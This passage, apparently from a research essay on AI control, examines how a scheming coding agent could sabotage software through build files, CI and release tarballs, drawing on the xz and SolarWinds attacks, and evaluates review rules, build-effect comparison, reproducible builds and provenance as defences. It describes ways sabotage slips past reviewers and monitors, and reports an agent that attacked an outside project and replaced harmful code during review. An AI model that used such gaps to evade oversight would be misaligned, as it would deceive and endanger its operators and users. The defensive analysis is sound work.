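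Detection can also have wider consequences. Anthropic (2025) argued in a pilot sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4 that a handful of unambiguous sabotage attempts could lead it to remove the model from key deployments, modify it heavily or monitor it much more closely. That would affect every copy of the model, whereas the people behind Jia Tan could have started again under a new name. But the argument depends on the attempts being unambiguous. If an agent had put the full stop in xz's Landlock test, a reviewer would probably have treated it as a typo, corrected it and kept using the agent.

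Finally, an operator can keep release work away from the agent. The xz backdoor depended on Jia Tan making the tarball, so this separation would have blocked that route. It would not have prevented the sabotage by full stop, which was in the repository. The separation also fails if the agent can edit the scripts that others use to make the release.

### How developers describe the threat

AI companies have begun to describe their own models as possible saboteurs. In 2025, Anthropic used the phrase "sabotage risk" for misaligned actions by a model that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. "Misaligned" means contrary to the values the developer intended the model to have. Such actions could include planting well-placed bugs in the company's systems, or backdoors that later AI models would find easily but people would not.

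In April 2026, Anthropic stated the threat more broadly. A model that writes much of an organisation's critical code might use its access to influence decisions or insert vulnerabilities, which could raise the risk of serious harm from later systems. Clearly undesirable actions count even if they raise this risk only as a side effect, but honest mistakes and deliberate misuse by people do not. Anthropic thought that if Mythos Preview did insert a vulnerability, it would most likely do so to get past an obstacle in another task.

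Under this definition, an agent is part of the threat if, to finish its work, it knowingly disables a scanner it was forbidden to touch, even if it has no hidden aim. thezvi reads the August assessment as focusing on intentional harm and argues that incidental harm deserves more attention. That criticism has some force for build files, because the scanner is off whether or not the agent intended harm.

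Anthropic does not treat build files separately from other code in either of its accounts of code backdoors. In the 2025 assessment, it judged that this kind of sabotage would require few harmful actions but highly complex ones, since a backdoor would have to add greatly to existing weaknesses and escape human notice. The xz backdoor fits that description, but the Landlock edit does not, because it disabled a security feature in one build system with a single character. It did little damage, but a similarly small edit to a more widely used build file could do more.

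According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low" that August, citing recent cybersecurity incidents. In the most serious case at AISI, the agent attacked an outside project to complete its assigned task. Neither AISI's investigation nor Anthropic's established a case of a scheming agent sabotaging its own operator through a build file, though such a case could have gone undetected or unpublished.

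### How far past attacks are evidence about agents

In a control setting, the defender assumes that the agent may be hostile and asks what it could achieve. The xz and SolarWinds attacks show that harmful code can enter widely used software during a build, and that tests and valid signatures can fail to stop it. An agent with the attackers' permissions would have the same opportunities, though it might lack the skill to use them.

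The attacks don't show how likely an agent is to attempt sabotage, or how often it would succeed, because the public knows only about attacks that someone discovered. Lins and colleagues think defenders have to assume that similarly sophisticated attacks are under way against other products, including closed-source ones. This is a sensible precaution, though it isn't based on a count of real attacks.

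Past cases may also be a poor guide to how someone would discover sabotage by an in-house agent. Outsiders uncovered both earlier attacks. Freund was investigating slow logins, and FireEye was a customer and security firm with its own reasons to investigate. An AI company's internal tool has far fewer users who might notice a half-second delay, and outside experts generally can't inspect its source. But the company controls the machines that build and run the tool, so it can examine the whole process without anyone else's permission.

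### Would guarding build files only move the sabotage?

A capable saboteur may not need a build file. It could put a subtle flaw in the program's ordinary code, where it would look like a common programming mistake. If an organisation guarded its build files more closely, a hostile agent might sabotage the ordinary code instead.

Jia Tan's history supports this objection. In November 2021, the same account submitted a change to libarchive, another free software project, that replaced a safe printing function with a less secure one. The project merged it without noticing anything suspicious. Lins and colleagues are still uncertain whether the change was connected to the xz attack. They use the word "bugdoor" for a backdoor that someone can plausibly defend as a genuine bug, and they expect such attacks to remain possible even if projects adopt every remedy they suggest. The SolarWinds attackers'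 harmful code was also in an ordinary source file, although they needed control of the build server to put it there.

Build files, however, give a saboteur greater reach. A flaw in ordinary code usually has to be somewhere the attacker can later exploit it, while a compiler option can affect every source file in the project. The xz script added a hidden object file to the library without changing any C file in the repository. But greater reach doesn't necessarily mean more harm, since one flaw in the code that checks passwords can be enough to take over a server.

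Build scripts also differ from ordinary code in privilege, though the difference is smaller than it first appears. Packaging and installation scripts may run as root, while an ordinary function has only the privileges of the program that calls it. But CI runs ordinary code during tests, so an agent that can add a function and a test for it can run code on the CI server without editing a workflow or a Makefile. To protect the server, the organisation has to isolate the tests and limit their credentials, whatever rules it has for build files.

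The best reply to the objection is that a build edit can turn off some of the checks that a flaw in ordinary code has to get past, which include the project's tests, scanners and reviewers. The two methods can work together, as they did when Jia Tan disabled ifunc in OSS-Fuzz before adding the backdoor. Guarding build files therefore helps protect ordinary code too. A saboteur that moves from a Makefile to a C file at least has to work in code that reviewers comment on more often and that automatic tools usually scan.

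It is unknown how much harder this makes the saboteur's task, and the comment rates from Qt and Eclipse are not enough to determine it. A well-made bugdoor might pass every test and scanner, especially in C, where a small memory-handling mistake can be exploitable. If the agent needs only one such flaw, guarding build files does little except keep the other checks running. Guarding them helps much more against an agent that tries to steal CI credentials, switch off a scanner or make the artifact differ from its source.

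Some defences work against both methods. Lins and colleagues suggest running third-party library code in a separate process with few permissions, as web browsers do with some components and Android does with media software. If liblzma had run this way, its code could not have changed a function address inside sshd. The same separation would limit the damage from a flaw in an ordinary C file. But passing data between processes slows a program down, and developers have so far had to design most such separations by hand.

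An organisation therefore has good reason to review build files at least as strictly as its other security-sensitive code. Taking reviewers away from the rest of the program to do this would help much less, and might even leave the organisation worse off.

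## How can an agent's build edits be checked before they are merged?

Strict review of build files takes staff time, so an organisation first has to pick out which of its agents' edits need it. It can select edits by file path, for example by sending every change to a Makefile to a particular reviewer, or by effect, sending that reviewer only the changes that make the build do something new. Code-hosting services already support selection by path. Selection by effect should leave people less to read, but the tools for it are much less mature.

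### Which files go on the list

For the small C image library, the list would start with the build definitions (configure.ac, Makefile.am, CMakeLists.txt and debian/rules) and any m4 macro files. It would also include CI workflows, because they control which checks run and with which credentials. Projects in other languages would add package.json, binding.gyp or setup.py, which can run code during installation. Lockfiles belong on the list too, because changing one can bring new outside code into the build.

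Binary test fixtures are the least obvious entry on the list, but the xz backdoor was hidden in two of them. The list should also cover the settings that control the checks, including the list itself. Otherwise an agent could take a file off the list in one pull request and edit that file in the next.

### How owners and second approvers work

On GitHub, the list can be a file named CODEOWNERS, which pairs path patterns with people or teams. GitHub's *About code owners* explains that the service automatically asks a file's owner to review any pull request that changes the file, once the pull request is no longer a draft. An administrator can also make the owner's approval a condition of merging. GitHub reads CODEOWNERS from the branch that the pull request would change, so a pull request can't remove its own reviewer. Once an edit to CODEOWNERS is merged, though, it applies to later pull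 requests, so GitHub recommends giving CODEOWNERS an owner too.

Mistakes in GitHub's CODEOWNERS file can remove protection without anyone noticing. If several patterns match a path, only the last one counts, so a general rule near the bottom can override a strict one near the top. GitHub skips any line with invalid syntax. If a line names two owners, approval from either is enough.

An organisation that wants two people to approve an edit needs a different rule. GitHub's *Required reviewer rule is now generally available* (2026) describes one that requires a set number of approvals from a named team for files matching a pattern, and gives the example of two security reviewers for authentication code. A screenshot in GitHub's *Required review by specific teams now available in rulesets* (2025) shows the rule applied to workflow and other YAML files.

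It also matters whose approval counts, since the person who started an agent is often the only one to review its work. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, if a repository requires approvals, the approval of the person who asked Copilot, GitHub's own agent, to do the work doesn't count towards the required number, so somebody else has to approve. An organisation that runs another company's agent under a separate bot account should check whether an equivalent rule applies, because the requester might otherwise count as an independent reviewer.

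An approval can also become outdated if the code changes after review. The agent in AISI's test twice replaced the harmful code in its pull request while people were discussing it. GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets* describes an option that cancels existing approvals when new commits alter the changes a reviewer approved. The option is off by default, and there is little reason to leave it off for build files.

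By default, an automated Copilot reviewer also checks Copilot's code. This may well catch honest mistakes, but in a control setting it should not count as the second approver.

### What coding-agent products restrict by default

GitHub lets its Copilot cloud agent push to only one branch. The agent cannot mark its pull request as ready for review, approve it or merge it. CI workflows don't run on the pull request until someone with write access presses a button. Without this hold, CI could run a harmful build script with the job's credentials before any reviewer had read it.

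The person who gives approval still has to know where to look. GitHub advises particular care with changes to the .github/workflows/ directory. That advice is sensible but too narrow, because a workflow the agent didn't change will still run the agent's version of the Makefile and the tests.

Administrators can turn the hold off. GitHub introduced this setting in March (*Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows*, 2026) because waiting for a person slows the agent and delays test results. GitHub warns on the settings page that unreviewed code may then gain write access to the repository or reach the secrets stored for CI. Teams that rely heavily on agents have the strongest reason to use the setting, but they would also run the most agent-written code without review.

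GitHub Agentic Workflows, a separate product for running agents inside CI, goes further. According to GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)*, the agent records its changes in a file instead of pushing them, and a separate job with its own permissions applies them and opens the pull request. By default, that job refuses changes to any file on a protected list, but the organisation can set it to file an issue instead, so that a person decides, or to allow the change. Pull requests made this way don't start CI by default, and an agent needs an additional permission to change workflow files.

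The protected list covers package manifests and lockfiles for many languages, including package.json, setup.py and Gradle's build.gradle. It also covers every top-level directory whose name begins with a dot, such as .github. It does not include Makefile, configure.ac, CMakeLists.txt, m4 files or test fixtures. A C project that relied on the default list would leave most of its build unprotected.

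The same product has a stricter option that lets the agent change only the files on a list. The image library's maintainers could restrict the list to C source and header files, and the job would reject changes to any build file or fixture without anyone having to identify them all in advance. The agent could no longer repair the build, so this option suits narrow tasks better than general maintenance.

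Products that run on a developer's own machine protect fewer files. In its usual preset, OpenAI's Codex can edit files and run commands in the project directory without asking. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* lists three directories that stay read-only: .git, .agents and .codex. These hold the project's history and the agent's settings, but no build files. OpenAI also offers a second AI agent that reviews requests for approval, but editing a Makefile inside the project doesn't require approval, so the second agent never assesses the edit.

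Anthropic similarly has its Claude Code agent ask before writing to protected paths, except in a mode that bypasses permissions and in some planning sessions. These paths include .git, .claude and .husky, which holds scripts that Git runs automatically. For the version that works inside GitHub's CI, Anthropic's *Claude Code GitHub Actions* treats CI not running on Claude's commits as a fault and explains how to fix it. GitHub, by contrast, holds CI on Copilot's commits by default. Both choices are defensible, but an organisation that moves from Copilot to Claude could lose that hold without deciding to.

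Much of this protection is aimed at outsiders. GitHub says it protects these files because an agent might change them inadvertently or because of prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that the agent reads. A separate job that blocks such changes will also block them when the agent is scheming, because the check doesn't depend on the agent's reason for making them.

### Flagging an edit by what it does

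The path rule sends a corrected comment in a Makefile to the same reviewer as a new command that downloads a program. An organisation can tell the two apart by building the project twice on identical machines, once with the edit and once without, and comparing what each build did.

A person should review four kinds of difference between the old build and the edited one. The edited build may run a command or contact a server that the old one did not. A stage of the build may read files that belong to another stage, for example when compilation opens test data. And a check may become weaker, because the build runs fewer tests, drops a protective compiler option or stops detecting a security feature it used to detect.

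Pappas and Gazzillo suggest existing tools for collecting most of this information. A checker can compare file timestamps and environment variables before and after a stage, then read the shell command history. It can also run the stage under strace, a Linux tool that records a program's requests to the operating system, such as to open a file or a network connection. GitHub already flags one effect by adding a warning to the text of the pull request if Copilot's firewall blocks an internet request from the agent.

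Searching the changed lines for suspicious words would take less work, but it would have missed the xz script, which was compressed inside a test fixture. A checker that monitors the build would have recorded the build reading the fixture and running the commands that followed.

Watching a build shows only what it does on that run, so the checker has to build the project in the same ways that the organisation and its users do, including packaging. It has to run these builds on a disposable machine without credentials, because the edit may be hostile.

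Building a large project twice for every change may take too much computing time. Pappas and Gazzillo plan to predict a stage's behaviour from the build files without running them, but they have not yet built a tool that does this.

### Phase isolation and the Foreman prototype

The third kind of difference, a read across stages, has received the most specific attention. Pappas and Gazzillo define phase isolation as the property that each stage of a build runs with a well-defined set of permissions, limited to what it needs. They describe their prototype, a 177-line Python program called Foreman, as the first checker of its kind.

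Foreman starts from a JSON permission file that lists, for each stage, the command that runs it and the paths it may not access. For the xz example, the file only needed to specify that the compile stage runs make and may not access anything in tests/files/, where xz keeps its test fixtures. This is a natural rule for almost any C project, and someone who had never heard of the backdoor could have written it.

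Foreman gets each file's last access time from the operating system before and after each stage. If the time has moved forward, Foreman treats the stage as having accessed the file, and it logs a warning if the permission file forbids that access.

Pappas and Gazzillo ran Foreman on the compromised version of xz. It printed two warnings, which named only the two test files that held the hidden code. Foreman contained nothing specific to this backdoor, so the result is good evidence that a simple, general rule can expose a complicated attack.

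The evidence for Foreman still comes from one attack, and the researchers knew how that attack worked when they chose the rule. They plan to collect safe and vulnerable projects for a proper evaluation. Until then, nobody knows how many attacks Foreman would miss or how many harmless projects would break its rules.

A person also has to write the permission file. Foreman will miss reads from any directory they forget, and large projects have too many build steps to specify by hand. Pappas and Gazzillo hope to generate the permissions automatically from common conventions, such as keeping source and tests in separate directories. In a control setting, the agent must not be able to edit the permission file, so it also belongs on the path list.

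The researchers restricted only the compile stage. They write that if they had also kept the configure stage away from the test files, Foreman would have produced dozens of false alarms, because configuration does access those files. This limit is awkward because, in their own illustration of how phase isolation would stop the xz attack, the first barrier is a rule against the configure stage reading test files, and the compile-stage rule is only the backup.

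Some of those alarms may have been correct, because the altered macro read test files while looking for the hidden script. Running the same test on a clean release would show how many of the reads came from xz's normal configuration, but Pappas and Gazzillo report no such comparison.

The configure stage is harder to restrict than the compile stage, but it also matters because the attack was visible there in more builds. When a build of the tarball didn't look like Debian or RPM packaging, the macro still read the fixtures during configuration, but make then ran an unaltered Makefile. Foreman's rule for the compile stage would presumably have produced no warning in those builds.

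Foreman's method has technical weaknesses too. It relies on the file system recording every access, but Linux by default leaves many accesses unrecorded to save work. It cannot yet distinguish a stage that reads a source file from one that overwrites it, and SUNSPOT overwrote a source file during Orion's builds. It also reports a violation only after the stage has finished, when any harmful command has already run. Pappas and Gazzillo intend to run each stage in a sandbox that blocks forbidden access, which would have kept the hidden code out of the xz library.

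### Limiting what a build can do

Some precautions reduce the harm from a build edit even if every check misses it.

The first precaution is to build without network access or credentials. In OpenAI's cloud version of Codex, the machine can download dependencies during setup and use any secrets the customer has configured. OpenAI then removes the secrets and, unless the customer chooses otherwise, cuts off the internet before the agent starts. An organisation can follow the same order in its own builds by fetching the dependencies named in the lockfile and disconnecting the machine before it compiles anything.

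GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains why GitHub designed Agentic Workflows so that the agent has no access to secrets. All the components of an ordinary CI job share one virtual machine, and every process on it can read the credentials in environment variables and settings files. A build script is another such process, so it can read them too. Jobs that need credentials, such as publishing a release, should therefore run separately from jobs that compile and test an agent's changes.

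A disposable machine also prevents a harmful script from leaving something behind for the next build. GitHub recommends running Copilot on GitHub-hosted machines, which start fresh each time, and advises organisations that use their own machines to discard them after each job.

Isolating the build would not have stopped the xz backdoor, which needed no internet access or password during the build because everything it used was in the source tree. It would have hindered the attacks that used install hooks to steal credentials. The new default in npm 12 gives some of the same protection to anyone who hasn't isolated their builds, if the path rule covers package.json, where a project stores its exceptions to that default.

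Dependencies need a different kind of check, because nobody can judge a library from its version number in a lockfile. Copilot checks newly added dependencies against GitHub's database of known malware and serious vulnerabilities, but this misses malware that nobody has reported yet. Lins and colleagues mention Cargo Vet, a tool for Rust projects that checks whether someone the project trusts has audited each dependency. Requiring audits is slower, but it leaves unknown packages unapproved instead of assuming they are safe.

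A more ambitious remedy is to replace scripts with declarative build files. These specify what to build and from which sources, but leave the steps to the build tool, so they can't contain arbitrary commands. Lins and colleagues recommend this together with memory-safe programming languages, though they expect it to make attacks like xz only somewhat harder. A declarative file can still include a malicious dependency or omit a protective option. Switching would also take a lot of work in older C projects, which use scripts to adapt to many different systems. Lins and colleagues suggest that projects drop Autoconf and compile for a stated target system instead of inspecting the machine, which would also remove the need for modified tarballs.

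Their proposal for test fixtures is easier to adopt. Projects would store the commands that generate a test file instead of the file itself, and run them before the tests. A reviewer could read those commands. This would have been inconvenient for xz, whose fixtures were made by hand, but a short command can usually create a corrupt test file by damaging a valid one in a chosen place.

The rule would also have let Collin test Jia Tan's claim that the replacement fixtures were reproducible. He could have run the generating command and compared the result with the fixtures. A command that did only what it claimed to do would not have produced a file containing a backdoor.

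### What the two rules cost in reviewers' time

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company's agents submit 2,000 changes a week and 10% of them, or 200, touch a file on the list. If each takes 15 minutes to review, the company needs 50 hours of review a week, which is more than one full-time employee can do. Requiring two approvers doubles this to 100 hours.

The 10% assumption may be low, since Ghaleb found that 7% of agents' public pull requests changed a CI file, and that figure excludes other build files. Fifteen minutes is more than enough to review a version number but far too little to review a new macro.

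Now suppose the company builds each of the 200 changes with and without the edit, and 30 of them show one of the four kinds of difference. Reviewing only those 30 takes 7.5 hours instead of 50. Reviewers will probably also read more carefully, because somebody who reviews 200 mostly harmless edits a week is likely to start approving them at a glance.

The saving depends on the other 170 changes being harmless, and the comparison can't establish that. A harmful instruction might take effect only under conditions that the test build didn't meet, or have an effect that nobody thought to measure. It might also do nothing until a later edit uses it, as with a new fixture. Two edits could each look harmless and cause damage only when combined, so the company should compare each release with the previous one as well as checking changes one by one.

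It could also use some of the saved time to read a random 20 of the 170 each week, which would take another five hours. A single harmful edit among the 170 would have about a 12% chance of being read. If an agent submitted one such edit a week for five weeks, the chance that a reviewer read at least one would be about 47%. The reviewer would still have to recognise the harm. But if the company would withdraw the agent on discovering it, even these odds might matter to an agent that wanted to avoid being caught.

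The remaining 1,800 changes touch no listed file, but they can still alter what happens on the CI server, because an ordinary test can read a file or open a connection. Comparing effects takes machine time but no staff time until it finds something, so a company that can afford the computing should run the comparison on all 2,000.

### Both rules applied to the xz edits

The xz attackers made three changes that test these rules in different ways. The results in the table hold if the path list includes fixtures and the checks run on repository changes before merging.

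| Change | Flagged by path? | Flagged by effect? |
|---|---|---|
| Full stop in the Landlock test | Yes | Yes, in a CMake build on a machine with Landlock |
| Two malicious fixtures | Yes | No |
| Altered macro in the tarball | No | No |

The path rule would have sent the Landlock edit to an owner. In xz, that would have been Lasse Collin, who apparently missed the full stop when he committed the edit. A second approver might have caught it, but the project's only other maintainer was Jia Tan.

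The effect rule would have been more useful here. On a machine that supports Landlock, the old test succeeded and the new one failed, so comparing the results would have shown that xz had lost its sandbox. An honest version of the same fix would not have changed the result on that machine, so the comparison would have distinguished the sabotage from the fix the edit claimed to make.

A simpler check would also have caught Jia Tan's change. If a CI job on a machine with Landlock had always required the sandbox in the CMake build, it would have failed as soon as the change arrived. Any project can do the same for security features it expects to have, without special software.

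The path rule would have alerted a reviewer to the fixtures, but the reviewer would have had almost nothing to read. The alert would have helped only if the rule also required further information, such as the command that generated each file. The effect rule would have found nothing, because the build in the repository used the fixtures only in tests, as it should.

Neither rule could have flagged the altered macro, because Jia Tan never submitted it to the repository. Foreman's two warnings must have come from a build that included the tarball's macro, because the fixtures did nothing without it. A Linux distribution could have run the same check while packaging version 5.6.0, but a check on xz's pull requests would have found nothing.

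## How can a finished build be checked against the reviewed source?

Reviewers approve text in a repository, but users run an artifact that a machine built later, possibly from other files. The altered xz macro and SUNSPOT's file swap both reached users this way. To know what it ships, an organisation has to compare the artifact, or the release tarball behind it, with the source that its reviewers approved.

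Daniel Stenberg (2021) described this gap in *HOWTO backdoor curl*, three years before the xz attack. He leads the development of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data over the internet, and was considering how someone might attack it. He thought a malicious pull request would be a big gamble because it would have to get past the reviewers and about a hundred CI jobs. An attacker could avoid both with what he called "skip-git-altogether" methods (Git records the repository's history).

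Stenberg made curl's release tarballs on his own computer and signed them with his own key. If someone infected that computer or his release scripts, they could add code to a tarball and he would sign it without knowing. No CI job would test the added code. Someone would have to compare the release with the repository to find it, and he knew of nobody who usually did that.

The signature is valid both in this scenario, where the maintainer is a victim, and in xz, where the maintainer who made the tarball was the attacker. A coding agent that can edit the release scripts has the same opportunity as the intruder Stenberg imagines.

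### Comparing the release tarball with the repository

The obvious method is to unpack the tarball and list every file that differs from the repository. Even for an honest release, that list includes generated files. *Verified curl* (Stenberg, 2024) explains that curl's tarballs contain several. Giovanni Biscuolo, in a message quoted in *injection via release tarballs combined with binary artifacts* (2024), calls peer review of such a tarball "pragmatically impossible".

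A better method is to rebuild the tarball from the repository and require it to be identical to the released one. The checker then doesn't have to read thousands of lines of generated shell. But different versions of Autoconf can write different configure scripts, so the checker needs the same tool versions as the person who made the release. The day after Freund published his findings, Stenberg (2024), in *Reproducing the release tarballs*, listed the tools he believed could affect curl's tarballs, including Autoconf 2.71, Automake 1.16.5 and Perl 5.38.2.

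The project has since put the tools in a Docker image so that anyone can get the same set-up. curl's *Verify* describes a script that fetches a release's source from the repository, generates a new tarball and compares it with the downloaded one.

For xz 5.6.0, the new tarball would have contained the genuine build-to-host.m4 instead of Jia Tan's altered copy. But as far as the investigations show, xz had no published list of tools at the time, so Jia Tan could have blamed a mismatch on a different version of gettext.

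The comparison is useful only if someone runs it. When curl introduced its script in August 2024, Stenberg (2024) asked in *Verifying reproducible curl builds* whether anyone was recreating the tarballs and answered, "Probably not." A company can solve this more easily than a volunteer project, by running the comparison automatically and refusing to publish the build if it fails.

If curl's script has no copy of the repository, it does a lighter check by regenerating the release from the files in the tarball. A harmful file already in the tarball could then end up in both copies. Even the full check shows only that the tarball can be reproduced from the repository, so a harmful fixture that someone had merged would pass. curl reduces that risk by banning binary blobs from its repository, and its CI jobs reject any change that adds one.

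### Rebuilding the artifact independently

The tarball comparison doesn't cover the compiled program. To check that, a second party builds the program from the same source in the same specified environment and compares the results. If the build is reproducible, the two artifacts should match bit for bit. If they don't, a tool such as diffoscope can unpack both and show where they differ.

Most mismatches have innocent causes. In *reproduce.debian.net*, a talk about Debian's rebuilding service, Levsen (2026) lists timestamps and build paths as the most common, but adds that there might be backdoors among the rest. An organisation has to remove the innocent differences first, or its staff will learn to ignore the warnings.

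This check could have exposed the SolarWinds attack, because a second machine without SUNSPOT would have produced a clean library. But the mismatch would have stood out only if Orion's build had been reproducible. SolarWinds would also have had to compare the libraries before signing them, because a machine without the signing key cannot reproduce the signature.

With xz, independent rebuilding would have given false comfort, since rebuilds from the same poisoned tarball would have matched, as Bachmeyer pointed out.

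Kenichiro Muto and Kuniyasu Suzaki argue, in a paper summarised by the Reproducible Builds project (2026), that rebuilding can reproduce a compromised build without detecting it. They propose instead recording which files a build actually reads and letting outsiders verify the record. Such a record would presumably have shown xz's build reading its test fixtures, which the Foreman prototype also detected.

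### How much software is reproducible?

Debian has some of the best figures. Its service at reproduce.debian.net recreates the recorded build environments of Debian's published packages and tries to build identical files. Levsen gave these results on 9 May 2026.

| Debian release | Reproduced, packages for 64-bit PCs | Reproduced, packages for any processor |
|---|---|---|
| forky (in development) | 97.2% | 98.3% |
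| trixie (stable) | 95.6% | 91.7% |
| Security updates for trixie | 82.7% | 82.9% |

The low rate for security updates matters because people install them quickly. But it comes from a small group of packages, and only 15 source packages account for the failures on 64-bit PCs.

Progress on trixie has been slow by this measure. A 2025 notice by van Baal-Ilić already put it at over 95% on 64-bit PCs. Reproducible Builds reported 96.5% in October 2025, but that figure came from a stress test that deliberately varies the build conditions, so it doesn't show a decline. Paul Gevers, a member of Debian's release team, points out that rebuilding the published packages tests what users care about, which is whether anyone can reproduce the programs they run, though some people call it the easy test.

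Debian has also begun to act on the results. In May, Gevers (2026) announced in *bits from the release team* that Debian "must ship reproducible packages". Debian's software now keeps new packages out of the next release if nobody can reproduce them, and existing packages if they stop being reproducible. Maintainers can ask for exceptions, and older packages that were never reproducible can stay for now.

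Users can apply a stricter rule themselves. A demonstration tool called repro-threshold intercepts each package that a Debian system downloads and requires signed confirmation from two independent rebuilders before allowing installation. This makes some packages unavailable. On an example system in Levsen's talk, 60 of 2,268 installed packages were not reproducible.

Few organisations start with a reproducibility rate like Debian's. In February, Reproducible Builds (2026) summarised Oreofe Solarin's study of 2,000 GitHub repositories that contained instructions for building a Docker image. Only 56% produced an image, and 2.7% of those images were reproducible. After Solarin adjusted the build settings, 78.7% of the buildable images were still not reproducible. A company that ships its product as a Docker image should therefore expect some months of repair work before a mismatch is a useful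 sign of tampering.

DevGuard, a software security project, now builds its images on both GitHub's CI service and a separate GitLab installation, then compares the checksums, according to Tim Bastin and Jacek Galowicz. They argue that this protects better against tampering than provenance alone. That seems right, since an intruder would have to make the same change on both platforms.

### Provenance attestations

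Rebuilding takes time and a second machine. Checking a provenance attestation takes less work, because the build platform produces the attestation during the build. The current version of the SLSA specification is 1.2, according to SLSA's website in August 2026. It has a Source track, which covers how a project manages its code, and a Build track, which covers how code becomes an artifact.

SLSA's *Build* defines four levels. Level 0 has no requirements. At Level 1, the platform records who built the package, by what process and from what main input, but the record is easy to forge. Level 2 requires a hosted platform that generates and signs the record itself. At Level 3, the platform must also prevent builds from influencing one another and keep its signing key away from the project's own build steps.

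Level 2 offers less protection against an agent than against an employee, because part of its stated benefit is to deter people who face legal or financial risk, such as losing their jobs. Level 3 is more relevant because it requires keeping the signing key out of reach of the build steps, and an agent that edits build scripts writes those steps.

To use an attestation, the recipient verifies its signature and then compares the listed repository, source version and build process with the expected ones. These checks catch an artifact that somebody made elsewhere. SLSA gives the example of Codecov, a code-testing company, where an attacker used leaked credentials to upload a malicious file for customers to download. An attestation would have shown that the file did not come from the expected build.

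An attack in May 2026 on TanStack, a collection of JavaScript libraries, showed how this check can fail. According to SLSA (2026), the attacker opened a pull request whose code ran inside the trusted repository's CI. That code tampered with a cache that the release workflow later restored, much as the Cline attacker is thought to have done. When that workflow ran, the attacker's code searched the job's memory for a temporary publishing credential and used it to publish to npm. The 84 malicious packages had attestations that pointed to the correct repository and workflow.

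Relying on reports by security firms, the SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks security threats, calls this the first documented npm attack to ship malware with valid Level 3 provenance. But Level 3 is supposed to prevent one CI job from influencing another through the cache, as happened here, so the signatures may have been valid even though the set-up fell short of Level 3. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages*, the security firm StepSecurity says that provenance identifies the pipeline that made a package but cannot confirm that the pipeline behaved as its owners intended.

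The same limit applies to SolarWinds. If Orion's build server had issued attestations, they could have listed the correct repository and source version, because MsBuild had started from those files. According to SLSA, its higher levels make it harder for attackers to forge provenance and to stay on the build platform. That might have prevented the attack, since SUNSPOT had to stay on the server between builds. But once the attackers controlled the platform, its attestations would not have revealed them.

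### Checking the compiler

Two build machines that use the same compiler will produce matching builds even if the compiler adds a backdoor. Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained how a compiler could do this in his 1984 lecture "Reflections on Trusting Trust".

Thompson began with a compiler that recognises the Unix login program and adds a hidden password to it. Anyone who read the compiler's source would see this trick, so he added a second one. When the compiler recognises its own source code, it inserts both tricks into the new compiler it produces. The attacker compiles this version once, then deletes the tricks from the source. Anyone who then compiles the clean source with the existing compiler gets a compiler that contains both tricks, although neither its source nor the login program's shows any sign of them.

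David A. Wheeler developed a test for this attack, diverse double-compiling, which he published in 2005 and extended in his 2009 doctoral dissertation. It needs the suspect compiler's source and a second compiler with a different origin. Suppose the suspect is compiler A and the other is compiler B:

1. Use B to compile A's source. The resulting program will differ from A byte by byte, because B translates code differently, but it should behave as A's source prescribes.
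2. Use that program to compile A's source again.
3. Compare the result with the copy of A that A produces from its own source.

The two final programs should be identical, because compilers that behave identically have translated the same source. If A contains Thompson's tricks, the programs will differ, because the one that came through B does not have the tricks. Wheeler applied the method to GCC, the GNU compiler that many Linux distributions use.

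The test requires a compiler that always gives the same output for the same input, and B must not contain the same tricks as A. A match shows that A corresponds to its source, but somebody still has to read that source to know whether it contains sabotage.

Finding a suitable second compiler can be difficult. Laurent Huberdeau's master's thesis proposes using the Unix shell. His C compiler, pnut, runs in any standard shell and can build itself and a small conventional C compiler from readable source. Several independent shells exist, so a checker could repeat the build in more than one.

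Most organisations have more urgent work than this test. The xz and SolarWinds attackers gave altered code to uncompromised compilers. The test becomes relevant if an agent maintains the compiler. A simpler version of the problem arises if the agent maintains the Docker image that supplies the compiler to both build machines, because one edit to that image could change both builds in the same way.

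### Which check would have exposed which case?

The table covers the two historical attacks and a harmful edit that a reviewer has approved and merged, such as the full stop added to xz's Landlock test. Its entries apply if somebody performs each check properly.

| Check | SolarWinds | xz tarball | Merged harmful edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regenerate the tarball and compare | No, the attackers altered no source archive | Yes, if the tool versions match | No |
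| Rebuild independently | Yes, on a clean machine and from the repository | No, if everyone starts from the tarball | No, if the edit acts the same way everywhere |
| Verify provenance | Probably not, once the attackers control the build platform | Yes, if packagers demand it for the tarball itself | No |
| Diverse double-compiling | No | No | No |

Whether provenance would have blocked the xz backdoor depends on which step the attestation covers. Jia Tan made the tarball outside any hosted build platform, so a distribution that required Level 2 provenance for tarballs would have had to reject it. An attestation for Debian's own package would not have helped, because it would have accurately listed the backdoored tarball as the source.

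All these checks treat the merged source as correct, so a harmful edit can pass them once it is merged. For the Landlock edit, the tarball would match the repository, two rebuilders would each get the same xz without its sandbox, and the attestation would list the right commit. Levsen similarly warns that insecure software is still insecure when reproduced. Rebuilding could still expose a merged edit whose effect depends on the machine, because the two rebuilders' artifacts would then differ.

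A reproducible build makes it easier to review an edit before merging. A company can build its product with and without that edit and attribute any difference between the two artifacts to the edit, since timestamps and paths no longer add differences.

### What would have helped against the xz backdoor?

Lins and colleagues considered this question soon after the attack became public. They combined the published analyses into a path of five stages, from building trust to exploitation, and reasoned about how known defences would have affected those stages. They did not test the defences, and they describe the work as preliminary and partly speculative.

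They too conclude that reproducible builds don't help with a compromised tarball, so their more promising proposals concern the step before the build. Maintainers could make the tarball reproducible, or distributions could build straight from the repository, which Debian's packaging tools already support. Either change would have left out the altered macro, so nothing would have unpacked the harmful fixtures in the repository.

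They also suggest a transparency log, a public record in which a project enters each artifact's checksum and the exact version of its source. A user would look up the entry, rebuild the artifact from the listed source and compare the result with the release. If somebody stole a maintainer's key and published a false release, the real maintainer could notice an unfamiliar entry. Jia Tan was a real maintainer of xz and could have made a proper entry, so the log would have exposed the backdoor only if the entry pointed to the repository and someone had tried to regenerate the tarball from it.

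### What the agent must not control

These checks are of little use if the suspected agent can influence both sides of the comparison, so an organisation has to keep three things out of the agent's reach.

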